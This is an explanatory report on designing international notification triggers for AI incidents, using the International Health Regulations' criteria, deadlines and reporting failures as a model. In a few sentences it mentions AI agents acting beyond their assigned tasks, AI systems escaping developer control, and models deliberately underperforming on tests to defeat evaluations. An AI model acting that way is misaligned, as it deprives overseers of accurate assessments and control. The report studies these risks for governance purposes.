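# Designing international notification triggers for AI incidents: lessons from the International Health Regulations

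## What a notification trigger is and why AI incidents may need one

In international notification, a government officially tells other countries, or a body that acts for them, about a dangerous event that may reach them. Governments have bound themselves to do this for disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents. They have no such worldwide agreement for artificial intelligence (AI), even though thieves could copy a powerful AI model in one country and use it in another, and an AI system being tested in one place could reach computers anywhere over the internet.

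A notification is an official message from a state or company telling an international body or other states that a specified event has happened or may have happened. A trigger is the written condition that makes the message compulsory when it is met. Governments adopted a simple trigger for nuclear accidents in 1986, five months after Chernobyl. It requires a state to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency of any nuclear accident whose radiation could cross a national border, however mild the accident is at home. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, note that this condition depends on spread and not on severity. Their paper is the most detailed attempt so far to work out an equivalent condition for AI.

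Most of the vocabulary for AI incidents comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard has the same definition, except that the event "could plausibly lead" to such harm. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* describes the difference as one between actual harms and potential dangers.

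A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The OECD has no separate category for near misses because, according to Gomez and colleagues, its experts could not reliably tell them from other events that caused no harm, so they classed them all as hazards. If a thief copies an AI model but has not yet used it, the theft is therefore a hazard rather than an incident, and a duty to report "AI incidents", read literally, would not cover it.

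Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A 2025 California law sets the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, and can try to remove the developer's safeguards. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running programs or using websites. Journalists say that an agent has "gone rogue" when it acts beyond the task it was given. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading frontier developers, both disclosed such cases in July 2026.

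### Who learns of an event, and when

Suppose security staff at a frontier developer find on a Monday that someone copied the weights of its newest model to an outside server over the weekend. They know what the model can do, which safeguards a thief would have to remove, and roughly when the transfer happened. They do not know who has the model or where it is running, and they cannot find out whether anyone has been hurt.

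The next link is the national authority, if the company tells it. Its officials can ask the police and the intelligence services, and they can act within their own borders. An international body, if one exists, comes next. It knows only what states report, but it can compare reports from several countries. Other states come last. Suppose the copy is running on a rented server in a second country, and a criminal group is using it to break into hospital computer systems in a third. Officials in the third country can see the attacks but don't know what is behind them. Officials in the second could have the server shut down within hours if someone told them it was there.

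So the state that could stop the harm and the state that suffers it are both far removed from the people who first knew about it. By default, they learn of incidents mostly through news coverage. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents processes more than 150,000 press articles a day, and the largest public database, the AI Incident Database, relies on submissions from volunteers. Gomez and colleagues point out that neither receives structured reports from developers, and that most entries in the database appear weeks or months after the event. At a closed meeting in Singapore in October 2026, officials from several countries asked Anthropic and OpenAI for faster reporting of AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Ng's *Singapore International Cyber Week* (2026). AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) reported the same request from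 Singapore's home affairs minister.

A rule therefore has to apply at the first link, because nobody further along can supply the missing fact. It also has to apply before anyone has confirmed harm because, as Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, the developer that sees weights leave is unlikely to see what happens downstream. Under a trigger worded as "theft of weights that leads to injury", the developer in the example could confirm only the theft, and the hospitals' government could confirm only the injury. Neither would have to report anything until an investigator had connected the two, by which time the copy could be anywhere. A trigger that applies before harm has been confirmed is a pre-harm trigger. Gomez and colleagues want one for three kinds of event: the theft of weights from a model with dangerous capabilities, expert-level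 help from an AI system in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and an AI system's escape from its developer's control.

Companies need a duty to report AI incidents to their governments, and governments need a separate duty to report them internationally. If only companies must report, the information can stop with national officials, who may have diplomatic or commercial reasons to withhold it. A duty on governments alone would also leave a gap, because they could truthfully say that no company had told them about an incident.

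Developers are not always the first to detect an event. Gomez and colleagues describe a Russian influence operation that used AI-generated content in several countries and left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence services, journalists and media auditors found it. They also cite a finding that more than a third of recent recorded incidents have no known developer. For these events, the first link in the reporting chain is a government or a newsroom, so a trigger that binds only companies would miss them. A chain that starts with the company fits theft of weights best, and loss of control over an agent nearly as well.

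### Three reasons to involve other countries

Most AI failures are a matter for the company and country concerned. Gomez and colleagues accept this and would involve other states only where a national response alone is not enough, which they find is the case in three situations.

One reason for international notification is that an incident has already caused harm in several countries. No single authority can then see or control enough of the incident to deal with it alone. The European Union uses a similar test in cybersecurity, where its crisis network becomes involved if an incident has a significant impact on two or more member states. Few people would dispute this reason, but it does little for early warning, because the affected countries will already have noticed that something is wrong.

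Another reason to notify other countries is that containing an incident may require action abroad, even while the harm is still local but spreading. The paper's example is a political disinformation campaign that uses faked video and is run from outside the voters' country. The paper compares this to an epidemic, in which ports in countries without a single case may have to take precautions, and to a computer intrusion, in which only the country hosting the compromised machines can clean them up. The stolen model in the example above is another such case. This is the reason that justifies a pre-harm trigger, because notification is most useful while the harm is still small or has not begun.

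The last reason is irreversible harm inside one country with consequences elsewhere. An AI system might permanently corrupt a financial dataset on which other countries' markets depend, or cause environmental damage that crosses the border. Gomez and colleagues argue that such harm warrants coordination as a precaution because it is too late to intervene once the harm is permanent. This is their least convincing reason, because once the damage is done and no longer spreading, other states can do little except prepare for its effects, and a plain message might help them do that as well as a joint operation would.

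The paper distinguishes escalation from alerts. Escalation calls for a joint international response, and all three situations lead to it. An alert is a message for information or support only. It would be sent where a country lacks the expertise or resources to investigate, where the facts are scattered across several countries, or where a government has no legal power over a developer with headquarters elsewhere, as is the case in most of the world. An alert would also follow a near miss if the controls that failed at one company may be just as weak at others.

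All of this rests on comparison with fields where people have long experience of how harm spreads. People have much less experience with AI, and the authors tested their criteria on ten documented incidents and some variations on them. The political argument has moved faster than the evidence. In September 2026 the leaders of some twenty countries and of the European Commission signed the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which includes a call for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". Days later, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, asked a UN Security Council meeting for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged rapid systems for reporting and classifying them.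 The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, were not among the first signatories of the leaders' call.

### The case for national handling or voluntary sharing

The American government objects on principle. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, argued on behalf of the White House that AI governance has to answer to the needs of particular people and therefore "must be local". President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). On this view, a country can watch its own companies and deal with its own incidents. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a detailed way to do this without needing a foreign government.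 AI providers would notify a government agency, which would then have a say in how they change their safety and security procedures.

Such a regime would fix the first link of the chain, which is the harder one to fix, but it would not reach the rented server abroad. An administration hostile to global rules can still contact its allies. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported in June that American officials were discussing coordinated responses to certain national security threats with allied governments. Whether that is enough depends on where the stolen copy turns up, and a thief has good reason to choose a country that is not one of those allies.

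The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, makes a more practical case for limiting what companies must formally report. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* separates formal reporting, which is one-way from company to authority and triggered by a specific event, from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among people who trust each other. The Forum argues that near misses and early warning signs belong in the exchange. It warns that if the law requires companies to report too many minor events, serious reports will be lost among trivial ones, and firms that fear penalties or lawsuits will stop talking to each other. Six members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have piloted such an exchange since signing an agreement in March 2025. The Forum credits it with concrete safety improvements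 but describes none of them. An alliance of more than 100 companies and other organisations has since proposed an exchange for incidents involving AI agents. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would include deadlines, such as 72 hours for telling customers.

The warning about excess is a serious one, but the Forum's exchange among six companies does not reach the governments of the second and third countries in the example, though the Forum still plans to explore sharing with governments. The exchange also does not reach the people who use the models. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, made this complaint when he proposed an international reporting pilot in October 2026. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) quoted him as saying that users also run into near misses that reveal significant risks, and that these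 cases may not trigger any existing reporting requirement.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The Forum accepts formal reporting for serious events if the definitions are precise, and the American government wants to hear about threats to national security. Neither has accepted a standing duty to pass this information beyond the national authority. The argument for that duty is strong for the few events where other states must act quickly, but weak for ordinary failures. This suggests a short list of compulsory triggers, with voluntary sharing for other incidents.

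### Why the health rules are the usual comparison

Public health offers a working model. Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), a binding agreement of 2005, states must report potential international health emergencies to the World Health Organization. They must always report a short list of diseases, and they use four questions to decide whether to report other events. Gomez and colleagues call the regulations the most mature international incident-notification regime. The regulations suit AI incidents better than the nuclear rule does, because their drafters had to provide for events that nobody could name in advance. States must also report an outbreak before they know its cause, much as an AI developer would have to report a theft before it knew who was responsible.

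The comparison with disease outbreaks has limits. Doctors and public laboratories usually find an outbreak, whereas the first people to know of an AI incident are often employees of a private company whose share price could fall if it were disclosed. Unlike viruses, AI models can also change their behaviour when tested, and researchers have found some deliberately underperforming. Throughout the history of the International Health Regulations, some reports have come late or not at all, and designers of an AI trigger can learn as much from these failures as from the text of the regulations.

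*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, lists seven design decisions, including who submits reports, how far a risk must have materialised, and what happens after a report arrives. A rule between countries must first define which events count. A list confined to stolen model weights and lost control will be easy to apply but will miss events nobody anticipated. The wording must let staff check the condition at any hour and with incomplete information. Someone must also decide whether the condition is met, and the company that knows most also has the most to lose by saying yes. The deadline is difficult to set because a report sent within a day will be partly wrong, while one that waits for a full analysis may arrive after the stolen copy has been moved. The hardest question is why anyone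 would comply, since the first to report an event may also be the first blamed for it.

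## How the health rules decide what must be reported

For half a century, governments used a list of diseases to decide which outbreaks to report to each other. In 1951 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, adopted regulations that covered six diseases. By the 1990s, they had renamed these rules the International Health Regulations and reduced the list to cholera, plague and yellow fever (Hardiman, 2012, *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*). Governments had no duty to report any other disease, however deadly.

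A fixed list of diseases is easy to follow, since a ministry reports cholera once a laboratory confirms it. But a list works only for diseases that someone has anticipated and can diagnose, which rules out new ones. WHO's member states asked for the regulations to be revised in 1995. A Swedish institute for infectious diseases then drafted criteria for a general test of what to report and built them into a prototype that officials could try out on outbreak scenarios. PPHSN's *Scenario worksheet 2003* (2017), a training exercise from a Pacific network of health agencies, presents such a test as a major change for surveillance systems that had relied largely on diagnosis. In 2003, while the revision was under way, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new form of pneumonia, spread from country to country, and the regulations then in force did not oblige any state to report it.

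The member states adopted the new text in 2005, and it took effect in 2007. It covers any illness or medical condition that could seriously harm people, whatever the source, whereas the earlier rules described in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* covered only three diseases. By the end of 2011, WHO had posted 24 events from the United States on its secure website, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*. Half concerned influenza, but the others included an oil spill and contaminated heparin, a blood-thinning drug, neither of which could have appeared on a list of diseases.

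*Global Public Health Security* points out that once the duty to report extended beyond named diseases, officials needed a way to recognise the events it covered. Annex 2 of the regulations sets out the procedure for doing this.

### Annex 2 step by step

An official who learns of an event first places it in one of three groups, shown side by side at the top of a flow chart in the current text of the regulations. WHO circulated that text in its *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

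Countries must report even a single case of the four diseases on the always-notify list: smallpox, polio from wild-type poliovirus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. Annex 2 says that any case of these diseases is "unusual or unexpected and may have serious public health impact". Those are two of the four questions that officials have to answer about other events, so the list settles them in advance for diseases where the answer to both is always yes. WHO publishes a case definition for each disease so that doctors everywhere count the same thing as a case.

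Countries must always assess events involving another group of diseases, but they do not always have to notify them. This group includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, and haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, along with diseases of special national or regional concern, such as dengue. The three diseases on the old list are therefore no longer automatically notifiable. A country where cholera returns every rainy season may not have to notify it, while a country that has not seen it for decades almost certainly will.

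Any other event of potential international concern goes through the same assessment, even if its cause is unknown. In 2024, member states added a specific mention of unexplained clusters of severe respiratory disease.

The assessment consists of four questions. Annex 2 lists two to four sub-questions under each question, and a yes to any of them makes the answer to that question yes.

| Question | One of these is enough for a yes |
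|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Many cases or deaths for the place, time or population; potential for a high impact; a need for outside help to investigate or control the event |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | An unknown cause, unusually severe cases, or an odd place or season; the return of a disease that the country had eliminated |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | A link to similar events in other states; any factor that points to movement across a border, such as a patient who recently travelled abroad |
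| Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions? | Restrictions after similar events in the past; a suspect product that crosses borders; a connection with an international gathering or a tourist area; enquiries from foreign officials or international media |

A state must notify WHO if the answer to at least two of the four questions is yes. Eleven of the sixteen possible combinations of answers meet that threshold, so the rule favours reporting even before anyone interprets the questions. The sub-questions make reporting more likely still. If foreign journalists ask about a food-poisoning outbreak, that counts as one yes, and if the local laboratory needs outside help, that counts as another. A country with few laboratories will therefore reach two yeses sooner than a rich country with the same outbreak.

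No single question has to be answered yes. A serious and unusual event meets the test even if it will probably never cross a border, whereas the nuclear accident rule depends on spread alone. The looser health rule suits the early days of an outbreak, when officials can see that people are very ill and that the illness is unusual but cannot yet tell where it will spread.

A decision not to notify WHO is provisional. The flow chart labels such events "Not notified at this stage", and officials must reassess them when they learn more. If they know too little to complete the test, they should still keep WHO informed and can ask for its advice in confidence.

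### The 48 hours and the 24 hours

Each state must be able to assess any report of an urgent event within 48 hours, and must then notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The American review of reports from 2007 to 2011 combines these into a limit of 72 hours from detection.

States have a direct duty to notify within 24 hours, but assessing an event within 48 hours is one of the capacities they must build and maintain, alongside laboratories and emergency plans. The 24 hours start only when the assessment ends. A ministry that keeps an event under assessment for a week has therefore failed to show the required capacity, but it has not yet missed the deadline for notifying.

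Countries notify WHO through their National IHR Focal Point, the national office that sends and receives messages under the regulations. WHO's *National IHR Focal Points* says this must be an office rather than a named person, because WHO has to be able to reach it at any hour. Britain's focal point is in the UK Health Security Agency, but the health ministry must sign off each notification under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005*, a protocol that ministers updated in September 2025. For a disease on the always-notify list, Britain starts the 24-hour notification period when a laboratory confirms the case. Staff who strongly suspect such a disease may discuss it with WHO before the results are back.

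The first notification does not have to be complete. The state must then keep reporting new information, such as laboratory results, the number of cases and deaths, and the measures it has taken.

### One outbreak from the ward to WHO

Suppose a regional hospital is treating seven people for severe pneumonia on 1 March. Tests for the usual causes are negative. Two of the patients are nurses, and one of the nurses dies that day.

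The doctors tell the regional health office, which informs the ministry the same evening. The ministry's staff have until the evening of 3 March to assess the event. They start with the always-notify list. SARS or a new influenza could explain the symptoms, but no patient meets a case definition, so they turn to the four questions. They judge the impact serious because Annex 2 lists cases among health staff as an example of high impact, and they judge the event unusual because nobody knows the cause. Two yes answers are enough to require notification, so they need not settle whether the illness is likely to spread abroad. The focal point must notify WHO by the evening of 4 March.

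On 6 March the laboratory identifies the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, and engineers find it in the hospital's cooling system. The ministry tells WHO, and the matter ends. The notification was still correct, because the duty to notify depended on what officials knew on 3 March. If the laboratory had found SARS instead, the early notification would have given WHO two extra days to prepare. Under the old three-disease list, the ministry would have had to report the outbreak only if the laboratory had found plague.

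### When WHO hears of an event from someone else

If the ministry keeps quiet but a local newspaper reports the nurse's death, WHO may still act, because it can use unofficial sources, including press reports and information from other governments. Before it takes any action, it must ask the state concerned to verify the report. Within 24 hours, the state must reply or at least acknowledge the request, and supply whatever public health information it has. WHO must also offer to help with the assessment. If the state declines that help and the risk is large enough, WHO should tell other states what it knows. A state that finds an imported case must, as far as practicable, inform WHO within 24 hours, so WHO may learn of the outbreak from a neighbouring country.

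Many reports reach WHO through this channel. According to *IHR Operational Processes*, a presentation by the WHO official Hamblion, WHO's staff scan about 60,000 pieces of information in an average month. They find about 1,000 relevant signals, pass some 40 on for closer attention, and record about 35 new events. In 2022, 66% of states' replies to verification requests arrived within 24 to 48 hours, so about a third took more than 48 hours, which is twice the legal limit. Hardiman, who worked in the WHO department responsible for the regulations, wrote in 2012 that the focal points had mainly given official confirmation of events that WHO had first heard about through informal sources such as the media.

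The notification duty therefore matters less in practice than its prominence in the text suggests. WHO's power to request verification still matters, because a ministry that expects a request within days has less to gain from staying silent. Once the request arrives, the ministry must either answer or openly fail to answer.

### Who sees a notification, and who declares an emergency

A state notifies WHO, which may use the information to assess the event and to help. Unless the state agrees, WHO may make the information generally available to other states only if it has declared an international emergency or confirmed international spread, if control measures are unlikely to work or the state lacks the means to carry them out, or if the movement of people or goods calls for immediate international measures. WHO must consult the state before it shares anything.

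WHO then shares events with focal points on its Event Information Site, which is password-protected. Each entry contains the facts of the event and WHO's risk assessment and advice, and the focal point of the country concerned checks it for accuracy. WHO posts about ten entries a month. It also publishes a separate public bulletin, *Disease Outbreak News*, with about five items a month. Between 10 and 50 people work on clearing each item.

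Only WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The Director-General consults the state where the event is happening and, if the two cannot agree within 48 hours, decides without its consent after hearing from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The Director-General must consider the four questions of Annex 2 along with other factors. Wernli, Haustein and colleagues (2011), in *A Call for Action*, call this decision a second step, independent of notification.

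Hamblion counts 4,861 events reported to WHO between 2007 and 2022 and 7 declared emergencies, or about one emergency for every 700 events. A government that notifies is therefore admitting only that something may be wrong, and the matter almost always stays between officials. The drafters could set such a low threshold for the criteria test because a mistaken notification only takes up some staff time in Geneva and in one ministry. In the terms that Gomez and colleagues propose for AI, nearly every notification is an alert, and only a declared emergency resembles an escalation.

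### Do officials agree on the answers?

The test works only if officials in different countries reach the same result from the same facts. In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested this. They wrote ten short descriptions of invented events, from a suspicious pneumonia to an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, and invited the focal points of 193 states to assess them. Between November 2009 and January 2010, 142 did so. For each event, the focal points answered the four questions, decided whether the regulations required notification, and gave their personal opinion on whether it should be reported to WHO. Seven public health experts assessed the same events separately, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if at least five of the seven gave it.

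The experts found five of the ten events notifiable and four not. They could not agree on the foot-and-mouth outbreak, which left nine events for scoring. Across all ten, the median agreement among focal points on whether to notify was 78%. Agreement ranged from 76% to 91% on the six events that most focal points wanted to notify, but they divided almost evenly on the other four, with majorities of 54% to 60%.

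Sensitivity is the share of notifiable events that officials flag, and specificity is the share of other events that they correctly leave unflagged. The median focal point flagged four of the five notifiable events, a sensitivity of 80%, but also flagged two of the four other events, a specificity of 50%.

Sixty-four per cent of the focal points also broke the two-yeses rule at least once. They broke it in 15% of all assessments, more often to leave an event out than to report it. They answered yes to two or more questions 71% of the time, but judged only 66% of the events notifiable and personally thought only 62% should go to WHO. By the experts' standard, breaking the rule helped. If the focal points had followed it strictly, the median number of correct omissions would have fallen to one out of four, and they would not have caught significantly more of the events that mattered. The experts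 themselves always followed the rule. They reported less because they said yes less readily, which suggests that the weakness lies in the wording of the questions and not in the number of yeses required.

Focal points disagreed most about the risk of international spread, which accounted for five of the ten answers on which fewer than 60% agreed. Haustein and colleagues attribute this to an ambiguity. An official who considers what a virus can do will answer yes for a pneumonia that kills nurses, because it could be the start of something like SARS. But the examples in Annex 2 are mostly about circumstances, such as a patient who has just returned from abroad, and an official who looks for those will answer no.

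Focal points also disagreed about whether a moderate rise in dengue cases was serious, because Annex 2 does not specify how large a rise has to be. They were unsure whether an animal disease that rarely infects people could count. To answer the question about travel and trade restrictions, they had to predict what foreign governments would do, which depends on politics. But nearly all of them agreed on obvious cases, for example that heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water is serious and that burns from an accidental explosion will not spread to another country.

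One event was a fatal hospital outbreak of *Klebsiella*, a common bacterium, in a strain that no antibiotic could treat. Most focal points thought it serious, and the result depended on how they read the word "unusual". The strain was rare, but doctors have expected resistance to grow for decades. Just over half of the focal points would have notified, and the experts would not. Later the same year Wernli and colleagues, with Haustein among them, argued that outbreaks of this kind should be reported to WHO. A related strain had already spread from Greece to at least nine other European countries. The opposing view is that the regulations exist for acute outbreaks and that such bacteria spread slowly. The four questions set no time limit, so officials thinking in weeks and officials thinking in years can both read them correctly and disagree. This is a reason to treat the study's "correct"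 answers with some care.

The study has other limits. The focal points worked from a few lines of text and could not consult a minister, and they may have favoured notifying because it looks more responsible. WHO paid for the research and employed two of the five authors. The study scored only nine events, so one different answer would change the percentages a lot.

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the two-yeses rule on a larger set of events, all of them real. One investigator applied the rule strictly to 175 past outbreaks and other disease events, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts who had not seen the results then judged, with hindsight, that 46 of the events had been of international concern. The rule had flagged 44 of those 46 and 80 of the other 129, which gives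 a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of 38%. Roughly two out of three notifications would have been unnecessary.

The question about spread did rather well in this study, with the investigator's answers matching the experts' judgment in hindsight 81% of the time. The figure was 96% for travel and trade restrictions, 58% for unusualness and 50% for seriousness. The two studies do not contradict each other, because one measured whether many officials agree and the other whether one careful reader's answers turned out right. Together, their results show problems with each of the first three questions. If WHO ever needed fewer false alarms, Edelstein and colleagues would tighten "serious" and "unusual" first.

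Both teams thought it did not, as long as few notifications came in. They considered a missed epidemic much worse than a wasted assessment, and the number of notifications has stayed low, since the 4,861 events amount to fewer than two per state per year. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 76% of the focal points that had ever sent a notification said they based the decision mostly or completely on Annex 2. The next part covers surveys of why so many events never reach that stage.

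### What carries over to AI

Much of this procedure is not specific to disease. The most useful part for an AI rule is how the always-notify list relates to the criteria test. Drafters can list an event when they already know that every instance of it would pass the test, and leave other events to case-by-case judgment. Theft of the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities seems to belong on the list. Odd behavior by an agent on a company's own network seems to need judgment, because whether it passes the test depends on the details.

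Like the health rules, an AI rule could also treat every "no" as provisional. The power to act on unofficial reports would be at least as valuable for AI as for health, since Gomez and colleagues describe incidents with no known developer. Keeping confidential messages separate from public declarations would be at least as valuable too, because a company or ministry will report a suspicion more readily if someone else decides later, on more evidence, whether it is an emergency.

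The low specificity is harder to judge. The Frontier Model Forum fears that trivial reports would bury serious ones, and the study of past outbreaks partly supports this, since 80 of the 124 notifications would have been unnecessary. But the health rules have not produced a flood of reports, perhaps only because states report less than they should. Nobody knows how many AI events a similar test would catch in a year, and companies that run millions of agents could have far more events to report than 196 health ministries do.

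The first major difference between health and AI is that a few companies hold almost all the information about AI, so a duty on states to report incidents needs a matching duty on developers. Even health ministries often lack data on events outside their own field. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 133 focal points and found that 95% had access to data on new types of influenza, but only 39% on chemical contamination and 29% on radioactive spills. Other ministries or industry often hold such data. Only 45% thought Annex 2 fully relevant to chemical contamination, compared with 88% for smallpox, so its general test seems to work best for events similar to the diseases its drafters had in mind.

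There would also be fewer unofficial reports of AI incidents. An outbreak fills hospital beds, and relatives talk to newspapers. The theft of a model has no such visible effects at first, and the only trace may be in the developer's own logs. An international body could scan 60,000 items a month and find no sign of it.

A report of a stolen AI model would contain valuable information, which is seldom true of a disease case count. Naming the model and describing how it was stolen and what it can do would tell competitors about the product and other criminals about a weakness. WHO can give people in almost every country access to its restricted site because a leaked entry about Lassa fever does little damage. An AI equivalent would need to reach fewer people or contain much less detail.

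Rivalry between states makes this worse. A virus threatens the country that hides it as well as its neighbours, so governments that distrust each other still share an interest in stopping it. But a government might see the theft of another country's model as an opportunity, and might worry that reporting its own developer's losses would help an adversary's intelligence service. The health rules also make each state responsible for events within its borders, whereas a single AI incident may involve several countries from the start.

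The always-notify list depends on agreed laboratory tests, and AI has none. A laboratory in one country can confirm wild poliovirus, and a laboratory in another can repeat the test on the same sample. Governments have no comparable procedure for agreeing that a model has a dangerous capability or that an agent has escaped control, and a model can defeat existing tests by underperforming on purpose. AI also has little baseline for what counts as "unusual". Health officials can compare this year's cases with those of earlier years, and they still disagreed about dengue. Focal points disagreed wherever Annex 2 left a word without a threshold, so AI companies and their regulators would probably also disagree about a trigger that depends on an undefined "dangerous" or "serious". The closest thing to a laboratory result is something that staff can check in their own records, such as whether a file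 left the network or whether an agent used a password that nobody gave it.

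## Why governments and companies report late or not at all

States send WHO few notifications, even though Annex 2 sets a low threshold. Some outbreaks go unreported because no official noticed them. In other cases, an official knew but was waiting for another ministry's approval, the government feared how its trading partners would react, or staff could not tell whether the rule covered the event. These causes need different remedies. More laboratories could help detect outbreaks, and a clearer trigger could help staff decide what to report, but neither would speed up a ministry's approval or ease a government's fear of losing tourists.

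Two surveys touch on all four causes. In October and November 2019, researchers working with WHO sent a questionnaire to the focal points of all 196 states, and 121 replied. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* gives the share who thought each listed factor affected how promptly they notified WHO. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) covers people lower in the reporting chain. It draws on a survey of 56 field epidemiologists, who investigate outbreaks on the ground, from 19 countries and territories, and on interviews with 16 of them.

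| Cause | Factor | Focal points who thought it affected prompt notification | Field epidemiologists who rated its impact "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detection | Too few staff | 31% | 50% |
| | Too few surveillance resources | 31% | 48% |
| No authority | Lack of authority to report | 41% | 36% |
| Fear | How WHO would use the information | 53% | – |
| | Confidentiality of the report | 45% | – |
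| | Public image or media exposure | 40% | 41% |
| | Tourism, trade or the economy | 33% | 36% |
| | Blame or punishment of staff | – | 43% |
| Unclear rule | Uncertainty about how to report | 53% | 43% |

The two surveys measured how many people thought each factor mattered, not how many reports it delayed, and they used different scales. The order within each column is still informative. Field staff ranked shortages at the top, while focal points, who mostly work in health ministries, ranked them near the bottom and worried more about what happens to a report after they send it.

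### Outbreaks that no official detects

The first known patient of the West African Ebola epidemic fell ill in Guinea in December 2013, but nobody identified the virus until March 2014. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* (Bates, Moon and colleagues, 2026) attributes the late reporting to a lack of infrastructure and surveillance in the region. The epidemic killed about 11,000 people. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* (Broberg, 2020) reports that later inquiries held that better preparation and a faster response might have prevented most of those deaths.

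Talwar and colleagues interviewed epidemiologists who described why reports are late or missing in ordinary weeks. One said that a single health worker in a poor municipality may run disease surveillance, vaccination, rabies control and several other programmes. The same person said that reports from island municipalities without internet or computers arrive a week or two late because someone has to carry them to the mainland. Another said that many villagers go first to traditional healers, who have no part in the reporting system.

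States have a similar duty to send the World Organisation for Animal Health "immediate notifications" of certain outbreaks, and there are similar gaps in reporting. *Analysing WAHIS Animal Health Immediate Notifications to Understand Global Reporting Trends*, which covers 2005 to 2021, found that some events took more than 60 days to confirm or notify. The likely reasons include filing errors, distant laboratories and a lack of tests for new diseases. In Oceania, several diseases were discovered only because researchers analysed samples that were months old.

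People outside the health service may also see an event without knowing that anyone wants it reported. In the survey by Anema and colleagues, 71% of focal points rated awareness of Annex 2 in their country's health agencies as good or excellent, compared with 25% for agriculture, 10% for local government and 6% for energy.

Money and training can close much of this gap, but a government's willingness to look for outbreaks depends partly on what it expects to happen when it finds one. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) argues that a country with little reason to report will not run effective surveillance. *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* (Resources) adds that more revealing tests can lead to heavier sanctions and so discourage countries from searching. Some governments that seem unable to detect outbreaks may therefore have weak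 surveillance partly because they fear the consequences of finding one.

### Officials who know but may not send the report

In the 2019 survey, over 35% of focal points said that officials in other ministries had to clear a notification before it went to WHO. Ten years earlier, Anema and colleagues had found that 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices. Of those focal points, 89% thought the 24-hour deadline was reasonable. In interviews, they also said that delay was inevitable because senior officials had to approve notifications.

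*National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) uses 25 long interviews with focal points and the 2019 survey to describe what those other offices do. Some check the documents for accuracy, while others assess how the notification might harm the country. Many of the people who must approve a notification don't know the regulations. Only 55% of focal points thought that most or all of the relevant colleagues elsewhere in government knew how and when to contact them.

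Among focal points, 28% said they usually needed another 48 to 72 hours to tell WHO about an event after deciding it was notifiable, at least twice the legal limit. More than 10% said their country had no system for reaching the focal point at all hours.

Local officials can stop a report before it reaches the national government. An interviewee in the Asia-Pacific study recalled an outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that was unusual in the area. The hospital told the province, but the province refused to pass the news on because a new disease would have caused trouble for the head of the provincial hospital. The interviewee said that in such cases a doctor may bypass the province and call someone at the national ministry, but this works only for doctors who know someone there.

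In these accounts, lack of authority is hard to separate from fear. Requiring a signature from the trade or tourism ministry delays a report and gives a veto to the officials with the most reason to oppose it.

### Fear of what other countries will do

When Anema and colleagues asked focal points about contacting WHO early, 28% worried about needless media attention, 25% about alarming their own government and 18% about needless restrictions on trade or travel. When asked about contacting a neighbouring country early, 31% worried about alarming its government and 22% about restrictions. About four in ten had none of the listed worries.

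Some field epidemiologists said that lower-level colleagues hide outbreaks because superiors treat an outbreak as the staff's own failure. One had investigated cholera in a municipality that refused to declare an outbreak because it depended on tourism. Talwar and colleagues also found that some national governments notify WHO only after starting their own response. One interviewee described the sequence as confirming the outbreak, responding to it, and writing to WHO after a week or two.

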